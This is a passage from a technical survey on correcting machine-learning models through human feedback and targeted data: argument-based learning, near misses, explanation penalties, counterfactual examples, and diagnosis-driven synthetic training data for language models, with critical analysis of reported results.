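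*Reconciling Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven AI for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example of such a rule, which assigns a scan to the diagnostic class pT3 if it shows a tumor that touches fat. Suppose Aleph had instead learned a simpler rule, "the scan shows a tumor and fat". This hypothetical rule might classify most of the training scans correctly, because the two often touch. A doctor could accept the answer for one of these scans but reject the explanation, and require the rule to include the condition that the tumor touches the fat. The next version would no longer apply to scans in which the two are apart.

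The doctor can do this only if the background knowledge defines "touches". Schmid's defines it as sharing a boundary point but no interior points. A heat map could highlight the tumor and the fat but could not show how they are related, or that something is absent. Someone also has to read the explanations of correct answers, and correct answers usually far outnumber errors.

*Machine coaching* makes these corrections a regular part of training. The learner predicts a label, explains its prediction, and then receives an argument in response. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with basic argument-based learning, in which arguments come with the examples and do not depend on the model's current mistakes. In practice the difference is smaller, because Možina's seven steps also begin with a model's mistake and its explanation. The survey reports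 a mathematical analysis showing that arguments given in response to predictions can make efficient learning possible in some cases where labeled examples alone would not.

### Reasons from text and language models

Programs can also extract reasons from text. Možina and a project partner counted how often the names of animal classes and attributes appeared in the same sentence of the English Wikipedia. "Bird" and "feathers", for example, appeared together in 894 sentences. If a pair appeared together more often than chance would predict, the attribute became a reason for the class, but only for animals that had it. Attaching these reasons to the training examples raised ABCN2's average accuracy on the animal data from 94.5% to 96.8%, or about two more of the 101 animals classified correctly. The rules also became more sensible. One original rule for reptiles required that the animal not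 be domestic, although people keep snakes and turtles as pets, and the new rules dropped this condition.

Language models can now more directly answer the questions put to the expert. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes D-ID3, which grows a decision tree like Quinlan's ID3 but does not rely on a fixed list of attributes. To divide a group of training examples that the tree does not yet separate well, D-ID3 shows a language model some of them with their labels. The model proposes an attribute that might explain why the labels differ, and writes a short program to calculate it for every example. This is close to asking the chess experts why one mobile bishop was good and another bad. D-ID3 can test each proposal immediately by checking how well it separates the labels, but the new attribute can use only information in the original data.

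Other systems have language models write the conditions themselves. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* treats a misclassified text that no rule covers as a blind spot. A language model describes the patterns in such errors, and another prompt turns these descriptions into new rules. The patterns can come from several errors at once, so this is more like asking about a typical error than about the largest one. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a language model receives descriptions of the attributes and proposes rules for a decision tree before there are any errors to explain. The chess experts found this kind of general question very difficult, but it may be easier for a language model.

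A language model can also do the knowledge engineer's job of putting a reason into formal terms. Gao and colleagues use a language model to derive rules from failures and translate each rule into a standard form, using a vocabulary of actions and priorities that the model built from earlier rules. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a user describes a new fact or rule in plain English and a language model proposes a formal version. A separate logic program then works out what follows from it, and fixed templates turn the formal rules back into English. The user can therefore check whether the translation matches what they meant without relying on the language model's own account of it.

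When a language model supplies the reason as well as the translation, checking the reason against the training labels is not enough. For the pictures of black dogs and white or brown cats, the model could propose "the animal is black" as the reason for the label "dog". No counterexample would appear in step 5, because the training set contains no black cats.

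## Adding examples that contradict a wrong reason

Nothing in a training set of black dogs and white cats contradicts the rule "black means dog and white means cat". A person who notices this can add a picture that contradicts the rule, such as one of a white dog, so the correction becomes ordinary training data.

### Near misses

In 1970, Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from a few carefully chosen arrangements of toy blocks. Winston (2010), in *Lecture 15*, explains the method with an arch made of two upright blocks and a white block on top. The program starts with a description of this arch but does not know which parts of it matter. A teacher then presents more cases:

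1. The same blocks are not an arch if the uprights do not support the top. This is the only difference, so the program concludes that they must support it.
2. The blocks are not an arch if the uprights touch. Again there is only one difference, so the program concludes that they must not touch.
3. The blocks are still an arch if the top is red, so the program allows red as well as white.

The first two cases are *near misses*, negative examples that differ from a positive one in one decisive way. Winston points out that near misses always narrow the rule, while positive examples broaden it.

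In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) call a tower of blocks a "far miss" for an arch. If the tower differs from the arch in five recorded properties, an arch might require any one of them or any combination, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible reasons why the tower is not an arch. A near miss differs in only one property, so there is only one possible reason.

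Near misses can also reveal gaps in a training set. Rabold and colleagues wrote a program that replaces a condition in a learned rule with its opposite and looks for a case that fits the new rule. If the rule defines a grandfather as a male parent of a parent, changing "male" to "female" gives a grandmother. The program uses these cases to explain rules to people, but a developer could check whether the training data include similar cases. If the negative examples include no grandmothers, nothing in the data shows that "male" is necessary.

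If Winston's program did not record whether blocks touch, the second case would look identical to an arch, just as the penguin looked identical to the sparrow.

### Changing a feature and keeping the label

A near miss changes something that matters, so its label changes too. To remove a spurious reason, a teacher can change something that does not matter and keep the label. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, made this into a procedure called CAIPI:

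1. The program selects an example, predicts its label and explains the prediction, for instance with LIME.
2. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation relies on irrelevant features, the user marks them.
3. For each marked feature, the program adds one or more copies of the example to the training set. Each copy keeps the label but has a different value for that feature, which may be random or come from another example.
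4. The program retrains the model and selects another example.

The second step covers a case that argument-based learning usually misses, in which the model gives the right answer for a bad reason.

This invented example starts with 100 black dogs and 100 white cats. The user marks color as irrelevant, and the program adds recolored copies.

| Copies added | Black dogs | White dogs | Black cats | White cats | Black animals that are dogs |
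|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| One of 10 dogs and 10 cats, in the other color | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| One of every animal, in a random color | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 75% |
| Five of every animal, in random colors | 350 | 250 | 250 | 350 | 58% |
| One of every animal, in the other color | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the last row, color no longer predicts the label. A model that relies on color gets half of the training pictures wrong, so it has to use something else, such as whiskers or nose shape. Random colors weaken the correlation without quite removing it, because the original pictures are still in the training set. Correcting only a few pictures barely changes the correlation.

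In a model that adds up weighted features, if two copies of an example differ only in color, the difference between their scores is the weight on color times the difference in color. Training pushes the model to score both copies alike, which it can do only by moving the weight on color toward zero.

### Penalizing the reason instead

A developer can also leave the examples alone and change what the model is trained to minimize. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use this loss:

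L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term penalizes wrong answers. Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class.
- The second term penalizes wrong reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the user has marked feature j as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that feature changes slightly.
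- The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θᵢ, which discourages overfitting.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose a simple two-class model has a weight of 2 on color and gives a picture a 90% probability of being a dog. The derivative for color is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. With a weight of 0.5 and the same probability, the square would be 0.16. Training can therefore reduce the loss by shifting weight from color to features the user has not marked.

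Developers usually choose settings like λ₁ by testing on held-out examples, but those probably contain the same spurious reason. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger value the network did no better than guessing.

A penalty is better when a feature is easy to mark but hard to edit. For example, some photographs of skin lesions show a colored patch beside the lesion. A user can outline the patch in seconds, but making a realistic copy without it means replacing it with plausible skin. A penalty also takes fewer corrections. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) found in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that a few dozen marked pictures were enough for the penalty, while CAIPI, which adds edited copies, needed considerably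 more.

Copies are better when the developer cannot change how the model trains, or when the model has no usable derivatives, as with a decision tree. They also suit features that have no location to mark, such as the size of an object.

Marks can replace a lot of data if they are informative enough. Ross and colleagues trained a network to classify 25-pixel pictures in which matching colors in the four corners were enough to identify the class. The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. It needed fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant, though those marks came close to specifying the rule.

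### Early tests with planted faults

The first experiments used spurious reasons that the researchers added themselves. Ross and colleagues put a gray square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. In the training pictures, the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. A network trained without the penalty got 55% of the test pictures right. A network trained with the penalty did about as well as one trained and tested without squares, which got 96%.

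Teso and Kersting added similar squares to pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each picture, 86% with five copies, and 85% with the penalty. In these tests, simulated users marked the square perfectly in every training picture, which real users would not do.

Friedrich and colleagues repeated both tests and added a third, on photographs of skin lesions that already contained colored patches. They also calculated a wrong-reason score, the share of the irrelevant area that an explanation highlights. The scores in the table were calculated from LIME explanations.

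| Pictures | Measure | No correction | Altered copies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Accuracy | 78.9% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| | Wrong-reason score | 59.8% | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Clothing | Accuracy | 58.3% | 87.7% | 89.4% |
| | Wrong-reason score | 57.6% | 31.1% | 27.4% |
| Skin lesions | Accuracy | 88.4% | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| | Wrong-reason score | 63.6% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Both methods greatly improved accuracy on the planted faults, but neither improved it on the skin lesions. The explanations improved everywhere, though only slightly for the lesions.

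A different version of the penalty used explanations from GradCAM, a method that produces heat maps. On the lesions, the wrong-reason score fell from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with GradCAM, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME. Accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from fitting the model to the explanation method used in training.

### Counterexamples and penalties in gender classification

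In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on a naturally occurring fault. They collected 1,830 photographs of one person each, labeled half male and half female, and trained a network to predict the label. Such networks often rely on the photograph's background.

The researchers treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. For CAIPI, they added one, three or five copies of each selected photograph, altering the background with effects such as inverted colors. For the penalty, they used the loss from 2017. They also tried a hybrid of the two. They tested 22 settings in total, using recorded outlines in place of human feedback.

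The score for each explanation is its overlap with the person, where 1 is a perfect match. The table includes the most accurate version of each method and the version of CAIPI with the highest overlap.

| Method | Accuracy | Overlap with the person |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.58% | 0.316 |
| CAIPI, one copy, uncertain predictions | 75.42% | 0.343 |
| CAIPI, five copies, confident predictions | 66.10% | 0.502 |
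| Penalty, confident predictions | 72.35% | 0.356 |
| Hybrid, one copy, confident predictions | 74.85% | 0.463 |

One version of CAIPI produced the best explanations, but its accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Only two of the 22 settings were more accurate than the original network, and the larger gain was about two more correct answers on the 257 test photographs. The penalty reduced accuracy in all four of its settings and improved the explanations less. The hybrid in the last row offers the best compromise, with much better overlap than the original network and almost the same accuracy.

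Accuracy probably fell because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If backgrounds help predict the label in both sets, a model that ignores them loses useful information. In the tests with gray squares, the shade was random in the test pictures, so ignoring it could only help. A drop in accuracy on data from the same source therefore doesn't prove that a repair has failed. Satriani and colleagues did not test the network on photographs from another source.

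They also report that errors became more evenly divided between men and women. Women accounted for 53.8% of the errors with no correction and 52.0% with the version of CAIPI that had the best explanations. But that version made more errors for both groups. On 257 photographs, these percentages imply that misclassified men rose from about 30 to 42 and misclassified women from about 35 to 45. The outlines also include clothing, so a network that relied on stereotypes about clothes could still get a high overlap score.

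Confident predictions generally led to better explanations than uncertain ones. The usual advice in active learning is to choose uncertain examples, but choosing confident ones makes sense when the goal is to correct spurious reasons, since a model that relies on a spurious reason is often confident.

### When the user marks the wrong feature

The effect of a bad mark depends on what the user marked and on the method that uses the mark. Friedrich and colleagues tested marks on parts of the picture outside both the square and the main subject. With these marks, CAIPI's copies changed accuracy by about one point or less, and the 2017 penalty raised it by one to three points. A different penalty reduced accuracy by 22 points on digits and 37 on clothing.

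When the marks covered only half of each square, the improvement from copies on the digits fell from 20 points to 7, while the improvement from the penalty hardly changed. Every copy still showed the unmarked half of the square, and so repeated part of the spurious reason.

Marking a feature that matters is worse. In the invented example, suppose the user marks whiskers instead of color. The program adds dogs with cats' whiskers and cats with dogs' whiskers, all with their original labels and colors. Because whiskers no longer predict the label and color still does so perfectly, the correction makes the model depend even more on color. Looking for an existing black cat or white dog before retraining would help catch this mistake.

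### Removing a reason without supplying a better one

These methods suit spurious reasons because the user only has to know what does not matter. The model must find the right reason itself, so it needs another feature that predicts the label. In the test with 25-pixel pictures, the classes differed in the corners and in three pixels at the top. When Ross and colleagues penalized the network for using the corners, it learned to use the top pixels, but when they penalized it for using either, it did no better than guessing.

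The model may also replace one bad reason with another. After Friedrich and colleagues penalized a model for relying on the colored patches beside skin lesions, the heat maps highlighted dark corners in the photographs, a spurious reason the researchers had not known about. Researchers therefore have to check new explanations of the model after each repair.

If the model lacks a concept, there may be nothing useful to mark. Wings are relevant to flight, for example, and copies of the penguin without wings would not teach the model about wing area. The learning program must also be able to use the better reason. Teso and Kersting found that their copies had little effect on a type of classifier that tends to spread weight over many features, but clearly changed one that tends to use only a few.

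### Letting a model write the counterexamples

CAIPI's copies change a feature that a user has already marked. Generating a *counterfactual*, an altered example that changes the model's answer, can reveal a spurious reason before anyone suspects it. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) distinguishes true counterfactuals, which change a feature that determines the right answer, from false ones, which change a feature that does not.

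*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) uses this distinction to repair image classifiers. Suppose a classifier was trained to identify blond hair on photographs in which few blond people are men. An image generator alters a picture of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond". If the result is a blond man, the classifier was relying on gender. A teacher (a person or another model) compares the two pictures and judges that the hair is still blond. The system then adds the new picture to the training set with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier.

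The table compares this method with two others. Accuracy is the average over four groups (each class with and without the spurious feature), so a classifier can't score well just by handling the common combinations.

| Task | Original | Generated images without a teacher | Penalty | Counterfactuals with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
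| Blond hair | 72.7% | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactuals with a teacher helped on all five tasks, while generating more images without a diagnosis did not help on three of them. When the teacher's answers were random, accuracy on the square task fell to chance, so the benefit depends on correct judgments. In most experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. A human teacher also improved the classifier on the one task where the researchers tried it.

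The follicle task shows why counterfactuals can be more useful than marks on an image. Follicles usually grow larger as they develop, but biologists tell the two types apart by their layers of cells. The original classifier relied on size, which can't be shown by marking a patch of the image. After the repair, the counterfactuals changed the cells instead, so the explanations improved along with the accuracy. The evidence that the explanations improved is a set of example images, not a measurement.

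Judging every image takes time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reduces the work by asking the teacher for one decision per kind of change rather than one per image.

Developers can also use counterfactuals to train a model not to depend on a feature they choose in advance. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, tried this with age in data about borrowers. On one dataset, the model's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but the other attributes had to change 18% more to reverse a decision. On another, the other attributes had to change 66% less, but sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. A repair can thus improve one measure of the explanations while worsening another.

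### Edits that leave a new pattern

Editing pictures can give the model a new wrong reason. If a developer recolors only the dogs, and the software leaves their fur unusually smooth, then every picture with smooth fur shows a dog, and the model can learn "smooth fur means dog". Editing the cats in the same way would prevent this, as would adding pictures of dogs and cats that the software has recolored in their original colors.

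The generator's quality matters for the same reason. Bender and colleagues tried three older image generators in place of their own. None improved the classifier of cancer tissue, and two made it worse. They attribute such failures to generators that produce too little variety, favor small visual changes or fail to reach a usable result.

The same problem occurs with text. Bender and colleagues note that people have often written counterfactual texts by hand. Someone who turns favorable film reviews into unfavorable ones might do it mostly by inserting "not", and a model could then learn that "not" indicates an unfavorable review. Adding unedited favorable reviews that contain "not" would weaken this pattern.

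A test from *UNMASK* (2026) can help detect both old and new patterns in text. It uses examples that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label the cue suggests, and measures how often the model predicts that label anyway. It then compares this rate with how often the model predicts the same label when the cue is absent. If a model calls 30 of 100 favorable reviews containing "not" unfavorable, but only 8 of 100 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree, so it would not work on the original black dogs and white cats.

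## Training language models on data aimed at diagnosed gaps

One picture of a white dog contradicts a rule about color, but a single example rarely changes a large language model. To fill a gap in such a model, developers usually train it on thousands of new examples, most of them written by another language model. The work usually goes as follows:

1. Run the model on test questions and collect its wrong answers.
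2. Have a second language model, often a stronger one, describe the knowledge or skill that each failure points to.
3. Have a language model write new questions and answers about it.
4. Remove duplicates and examples with wrong answers.
5. Mix the rest with some of the earlier training data, known as *replay*, so that the model does not lose what it could already do.
6. Retrain the model and test it again.

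Most of these steps are routine when developers train on model-written text. The second step targets the data, so the targeted data has to produce better results than the same amount of data chosen another way.

STAT, a method that He, Panigrahi and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simple way to train a language model on its diagnosed gaps. A teacher model lists the skills that a set of problems requires and records which of them are missing from a student model's answers. STAT then either gives more weight to existing problems that require the missing skills or generates new ones. Reweighting takes less work, but it helps only if the existing problems cover those skills.

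### From a failed question to a concept or a chain of reasoning

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming with Data*, trace failures back to the training data with a system called ProDa, which derives the test and the training examples from the same map of a subject. A language model builds the map from textbook passages, and it has three levels:

- A *reasoning chain* explains a process step by step, such as how electrolysis deposits a metal.
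- A *relation* links two concepts within a chain, such as "acetylation loosens the nucleosome."
- A *concept* is a term that appears in a relation, along with its definition.

ProDa extracts the chains first, then breaks them into relations and concepts. Every concept therefore belongs to at least one chain, and a question about that chain can test the concept. The map covers 16 disciplines and contains 43,953 chains, 186,784 relations and about 228,000 concepts.

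ProDa builds its test questions from the chains and its first round of training examples from the relations and concepts. To answer a test question, a model has to combine facts that appeared separately in its training data. ProDa creates wrong answer options by replacing a concept with a related one, reversing a relation (such as changing "promotes" to "inhibits") or stopping a chain too early.

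When a trained model gets a question wrong, a language model labels the failure as either a *concept gap*, where the trained model lacks or confuses a piece of knowledge, or a *reasoning deficit*, where it has the pieces of knowledge but does not combine them correctly.

In one example, the model was asked why cells stop responding when the blood contains too much potassium. It identified the effects on the heart's electrical activity but missed the role of sodium channels, the pores that let a cell fire. ProDa labeled this a concept gap and traced it to the concept "sodium inactivation" and a relation about why the channels fail to reset. After training on new examples about that relation, the model answered correctly.

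When a model fails because of a concept gap, the new examples define the concept and contrast it with similar ones. When it fails because of a reasoning deficit, they work through the missing steps and justify each one. ProDa writes 20 examples for every failed question: 12 open-ended, six multiple-choice with several correct options, and two true/false. It fills the rest of the training set with replay examples about other relations, then retrains the original base model.

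The language model Qwen2.5-7B failed 4,804 of 14,072 questions after its first round of training. Targeting each failure with 20 new examples required about 96,000 examples, more than half of the 160,000 in the training set.

### How much the labels reveal

Each label rests on little evidence. The language model that assigns it receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer, but no reasoning, because the test instructs models to reply only with the letters of their chosen options.

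Two failures from Pan and colleagues' diagnostic report illustrate the problem. The model chose all four options on a question about the diffraction of light, where the correct options were A, B and D, and on a question about the forces in a curved rod, where they were A, B and C. ProDa labeled the first failure a concept gap and the second a reasoning deficit, although the model had made the same kind of mistake on both.

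In another case, about a trade dispute, the model mistook a proposal by the United States for the panel's ruling. ProDa labeled this a reasoning deficit, but the model may have lacked knowledge of the panel's decision. Asking about each fact separately, as in the earlier example about the time in Tokyo, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Wrong labels may not matter much if both kinds of repair data help with both kinds of failure. Pan and colleagues could test this by swapping the two repairs, or by giving every failure the same one. Without such a test, their results show the effect of the whole procedure, but not whether distinguishing between concepts and reasoning contributes to it.

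### What ProDa's gains measure

Pan and colleagues repaired nine models, and all nine improved on ProDa's test, by 0.77 to 32.67 percentage points. The table also shows how much each model improved on 12 subjects from MMLU, which played no part in the diagnosis.

| Model | ProDa test, first round | ProDa test, after repair | Gain on ProDa test | Gain on MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.35% | 63.02% | 32.67 | 1.53 |
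| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.42% | 67.87% | 17.45 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.12% | 76.30% | 6.18 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.86% | 70.79% | 4.93 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.25% | 75.97% | 3.72 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.54% | 78.84% | 2.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.35% | 79.52% | 2.17 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.79% | 67.46% | 1.67 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.44% | 77.21% | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The largest gain came partly from learning the test's answer format. Pan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored so low at first because it could not follow this format. Most of the test questions have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects exactly the right ones. Only 6.8% of the first round's training examples had this format, compared with 30% of the repair examples. All but 17 of Qwen2.5-7B's 4,804 failures were on questions of this kind. Extra practice with the format could therefore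 have raised every model's score, even if the examples had covered randomly chosen concepts.

A more serious problem is that ProDa used the same questions for the diagnosis and for the final score. Pan and colleagues kept the first round of training separate from the test by building the training data from relations and concepts and the test from chains. The repair data removed much of that separation. For a concept gap, ProDa's instructions supply the model's wrong answer and ask for at least two examples explaining why it is wrong and the correct answer is right. The repaired model is then tested on the same question.

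The final scores therefore measure how well ProDa fixes failures it has already seen, not how much better the model knows the subject. Comparing these scores with other models' scores is also unfair. The repaired Qwen3-32B scored 79.52%, above GPT-5.4's 76.82%, but GPT-5.4 had not trained on explanations of the test questions. Pan and colleagues show that their test ranks models much as 11 established benchmarks do, with an average correlation of 0.85. This supports using the test for models that have not trained on its questions, but not for repaired ones. Diagnosing failures on half of the questions and scoring the models on the other half would have avoided the problem.

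The MMLU results are better evidence because those questions had no role in the repair. All nine models scored higher on them after the repair than after the first round, though by less than two points. Part of this gain was recovery, since the first round had lowered most models' scores. Eight of the nine ended slightly above their base models, with a median change of 0.27 points across all nine.

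The repair did not reverse every loss. On C-Eval, a benchmark of exam questions in Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.64% to 49.54% in the first round and recovered only to 50.23%.

Another side effect appears in astronomy, which improved the least, or declined the most, of the 16 disciplines in seven of the nine models. Qwen3-14B's astronomy score fell from 72.5% to 65.5%. A likely reason is that ProDa allocates training examples in proportion to each discipline's share of all the errors. The scores imply that astronomy had only 200 test questions while most disciplines had 1,000, so it would produce fewer errors at the same error rate. For Qwen3-14B, this formula would have cut astronomy from 10,000 training examples to about 2,700. Allocating examples in proportion to each discipline's error rate would have avoided this.

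Pan and colleagues also compared ProDa with three other ways of generating training data (Alpaca, EasyDataset and DataFlow) on Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored 68.72% when trained on 1,000 examples per discipline of ProDa's repair data. The best score for any other method at any dataset size was slightly lower, at 68.12%, and came from Alpaca with 2,000 examples per discipline. With 5,000 examples per discipline, ProDa reached 72.11%, while the best of the other methods reached 56.18%.

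The gap at 5,000 is large mainly because the other methods did badly. Alpaca's score must have fallen by about 12 points or more as its training set grew from 2,000 to 5,000 examples per discipline. This could have happened because the model stopped answering in the expected format, though Pan and colleagues do not test this. The other methods also had no access to the questions the model had failed. The comparison controls for the number of examples, but not for answer format or access to those questions.

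### Checking a failure before training on it

*KSOD* (2025), short for "knowledge supplement on demand", first identifies knowledge that a model may lack. It then trains a separate module on that knowledge and uses the module to verify the gap. It adds the knowledge to the model only if this check confirms the gap. The module learns from statements of knowledge instead of practice questions, so an improvement is less likely to come from learning a test's format.

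*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs small models already in use and checks its diagnoses by trying to reproduce the failures. The system groups the failures in a model's logs and labels each group as fixable by training or as having an external cause, such as a badly designed prompt or an ambiguous request. For each fixable group, it writes new inputs that should trigger the same failure and runs the model on them. If the model confuses two labels, for example, the system writes cases on the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to be the problem, it takes inputs that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails.

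These probes show whether a failure is systematic, and the system uses the ones the model gets wrong in the repair. It also adds near misses like Winston's, called *hard negatives*. In one project, the system trained a spam filter on 4,458 messages. Adding examples of missed spam caused the filter to reject some harmless messages, so the system added harmless messages that looked like spam. Adding 55 messages over three rounds raised the F1 score from 0.983 to 0.997 on the messages used to guide the repair.

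Pioneer Agent accepts a repaired model only if it fails at most two of the tested cases that the old model got right. When the system repaired a model that sorts customer requests, its first attempt raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. A second attempt lowered accuracy to 98.5%, so the system went back to the model from the first attempt.

Sometimes the fault lies in the question or in the fact behind it. Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, check for both. They trained the model Qwen3-14B on about 6,000 medical facts for each of two diseases, with one question per fact. An example is "metoclopramide treats gastroparesis", a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They then tested the model with a second question about each fact. Another language model reviewed every failure and sorted it into one of three groups:

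- If the fact was wrong or poorly supported, they removed it.
- If the question did not properly test the fact, they replaced it.
- If both were sound, they treated the failure as missing knowledge and wrote new training questions about the fact.

The number of new questions for each fact depended on the model's past results on it. A fact the model had just begun to get wrong received three, one it got wrong again after an earlier success received five, and one it still got wrong after repeated repairs received seven. After three failed repairs, a second language model reviewed the case and could reject the fact, have the question rewritten, or classify the fact as valid but unlearnable for the first model.

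Fonseka and Jha report that the repaired models reached 100% accuracy on the remaining questions. This figure is a poor measure of the repair's quality, because the procedure continues until no failures remain and removes the cases it can't fix, including some sound facts that the model never learned.

In a more useful test, Fonseka and Jha next trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on questions that required one or two facts. They then tested the models on harder questions that required three, four or five. Models that had been repaired before this training improved more, and more steadily, than those that had not. But the repaired models had also received extra training on the same subject. Training a third group on the same number of extra questions about randomly chosen facts would show how much of the benefit came from targeting the failures.

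Errors in the training text may also be worth correcting. In *IndustryLLM*, Alibaba's Multimodal and Industrial AI Team (2026) had a language model look for false statements in documents about industrial products, such as outdated standards or wrong explanations of why steel resists corrosion. The system corrected a passage only if it could confirm the error. The team then trained one small model on the original documents and another on the corrected ones, in which the edits made up about 2% of the text.

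When each model had to choose between the original and corrected versions of a statement, the model trained on the original text chose the corrected version 52.2% of the time, and the model trained on the corrected text chose it 66.1% of the time. This shows that a few edits can change what a model learns, but not that the edits were right, because no independent expert checked them and the test counted the corrected version as the right answer. The team also did not randomize the order of the two options.

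### Criteria that separate one failure from another

EvalTree can show that a model is weak on questions about tax law, but not what its answers lacked. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses gaps in more detail using *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, such as "cites the controlling statute" or "identifies the right line of the accounts before calculating the ratio."

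The CRAFT method has a language model describe the ability that each criterion tests. CRAFT arranges these descriptions in a tree, with broad abilities at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. After another language model grades the tested model's answers, CRAFT calculates how often those answers meet the criteria in each branch. It then searches from the top for weak branches with more than 30 criteria. When it selects a branch, it excludes everything above and below that branch so that the listed weaknesses don't overlap. A language model then writes 40 questions for each weakness.

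Gupta and colleagues built their trees from 1,161 questions about law and finance, with a total of 20,443 criteria. They trained four small models on about 1,000 examples chosen by CRAFT, by EvalTree or at random from the same field. All three methods used the same training settings and the same model to write the answers. The diagnosis used none of the 13 benchmarks that produced the final scores, which avoids ProDa's main problem. Most of those benchmarks used short answers or multiple choice, while the diagnosis used long answers, so practice with the long-answer format was unlikely to explain the results.

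| Field | Model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance | Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Law | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Law | Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Law | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

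CRAFT scored higher than random selection in all eight comparisons, by an average of 3.1 points, while EvalTree scored higher in only five, by an average of 0.7 points. Diagnosis therefore helped much more when it identified what was missing from the answers than when it identified only the kind of question.

These averages depend heavily on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, for which CRAFT beat random selection by 3 to 8 points. Its lead was at most 1.4 points for the other two models. Some averages also include large losses. On finance, CRAFT's version of Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher than the random version at judging the sentiment of financial text but 12 points lower at answering questions about tables and text. The results omit the models' scores before training, so they show which method worked best but not how much any method improved the original models.

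Chance could account for some of the smaller differences. Gupta and colleagues measured how much scores varied across repeated runs of each trained model, but not how much they would vary if the model were trained again. In a second experiment in the paper, CRAFT's version of Qwen3-4B scored 50.4% on law, compared with 53.0% in the main results. Whatever its cause, this 2.6-point difference is larger than CRAFT's lead over random selection in four of the eight comparisons.

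In that second experiment, Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the level of detail matters by making CRAFT choose all abilities from one level of the tree, rather than broad or narrow ones as needed. Llama-3.1-8B's score on law fell from 50.3% to 43.6% at one level and 40.1% at the most detailed level. Both scores are below the 46.9% from random selection in the main experiment. Choosing data from a diagnosis that is too broad or too narrow may therefore be worse than choosing it at random.

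### When random examples do almost as well

*IndustryLLM* reports a larger comparison with a less encouraging result. The Alibaba team had a language model write questions based on industrial documents. The model in training answered each question eight times, and another model graded every answer from 0 to 5. The team dropped the highest and lowest grades for each question and averaged the rest. They treated a low average as a sign of a weakness in the model and added the question to the training data, with an answer based on the source document.

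Grading full answers can reveal gaps in knowledge that grading only the conclusions would miss, because a model can reach a correct conclusion for a bad reason. One question described an optical fiber whose light absorption had fallen by 16% during testing. The source document allowed a change of at most 10%. The model correctly concluded that the fiber had failed, but said the limit was 5%.

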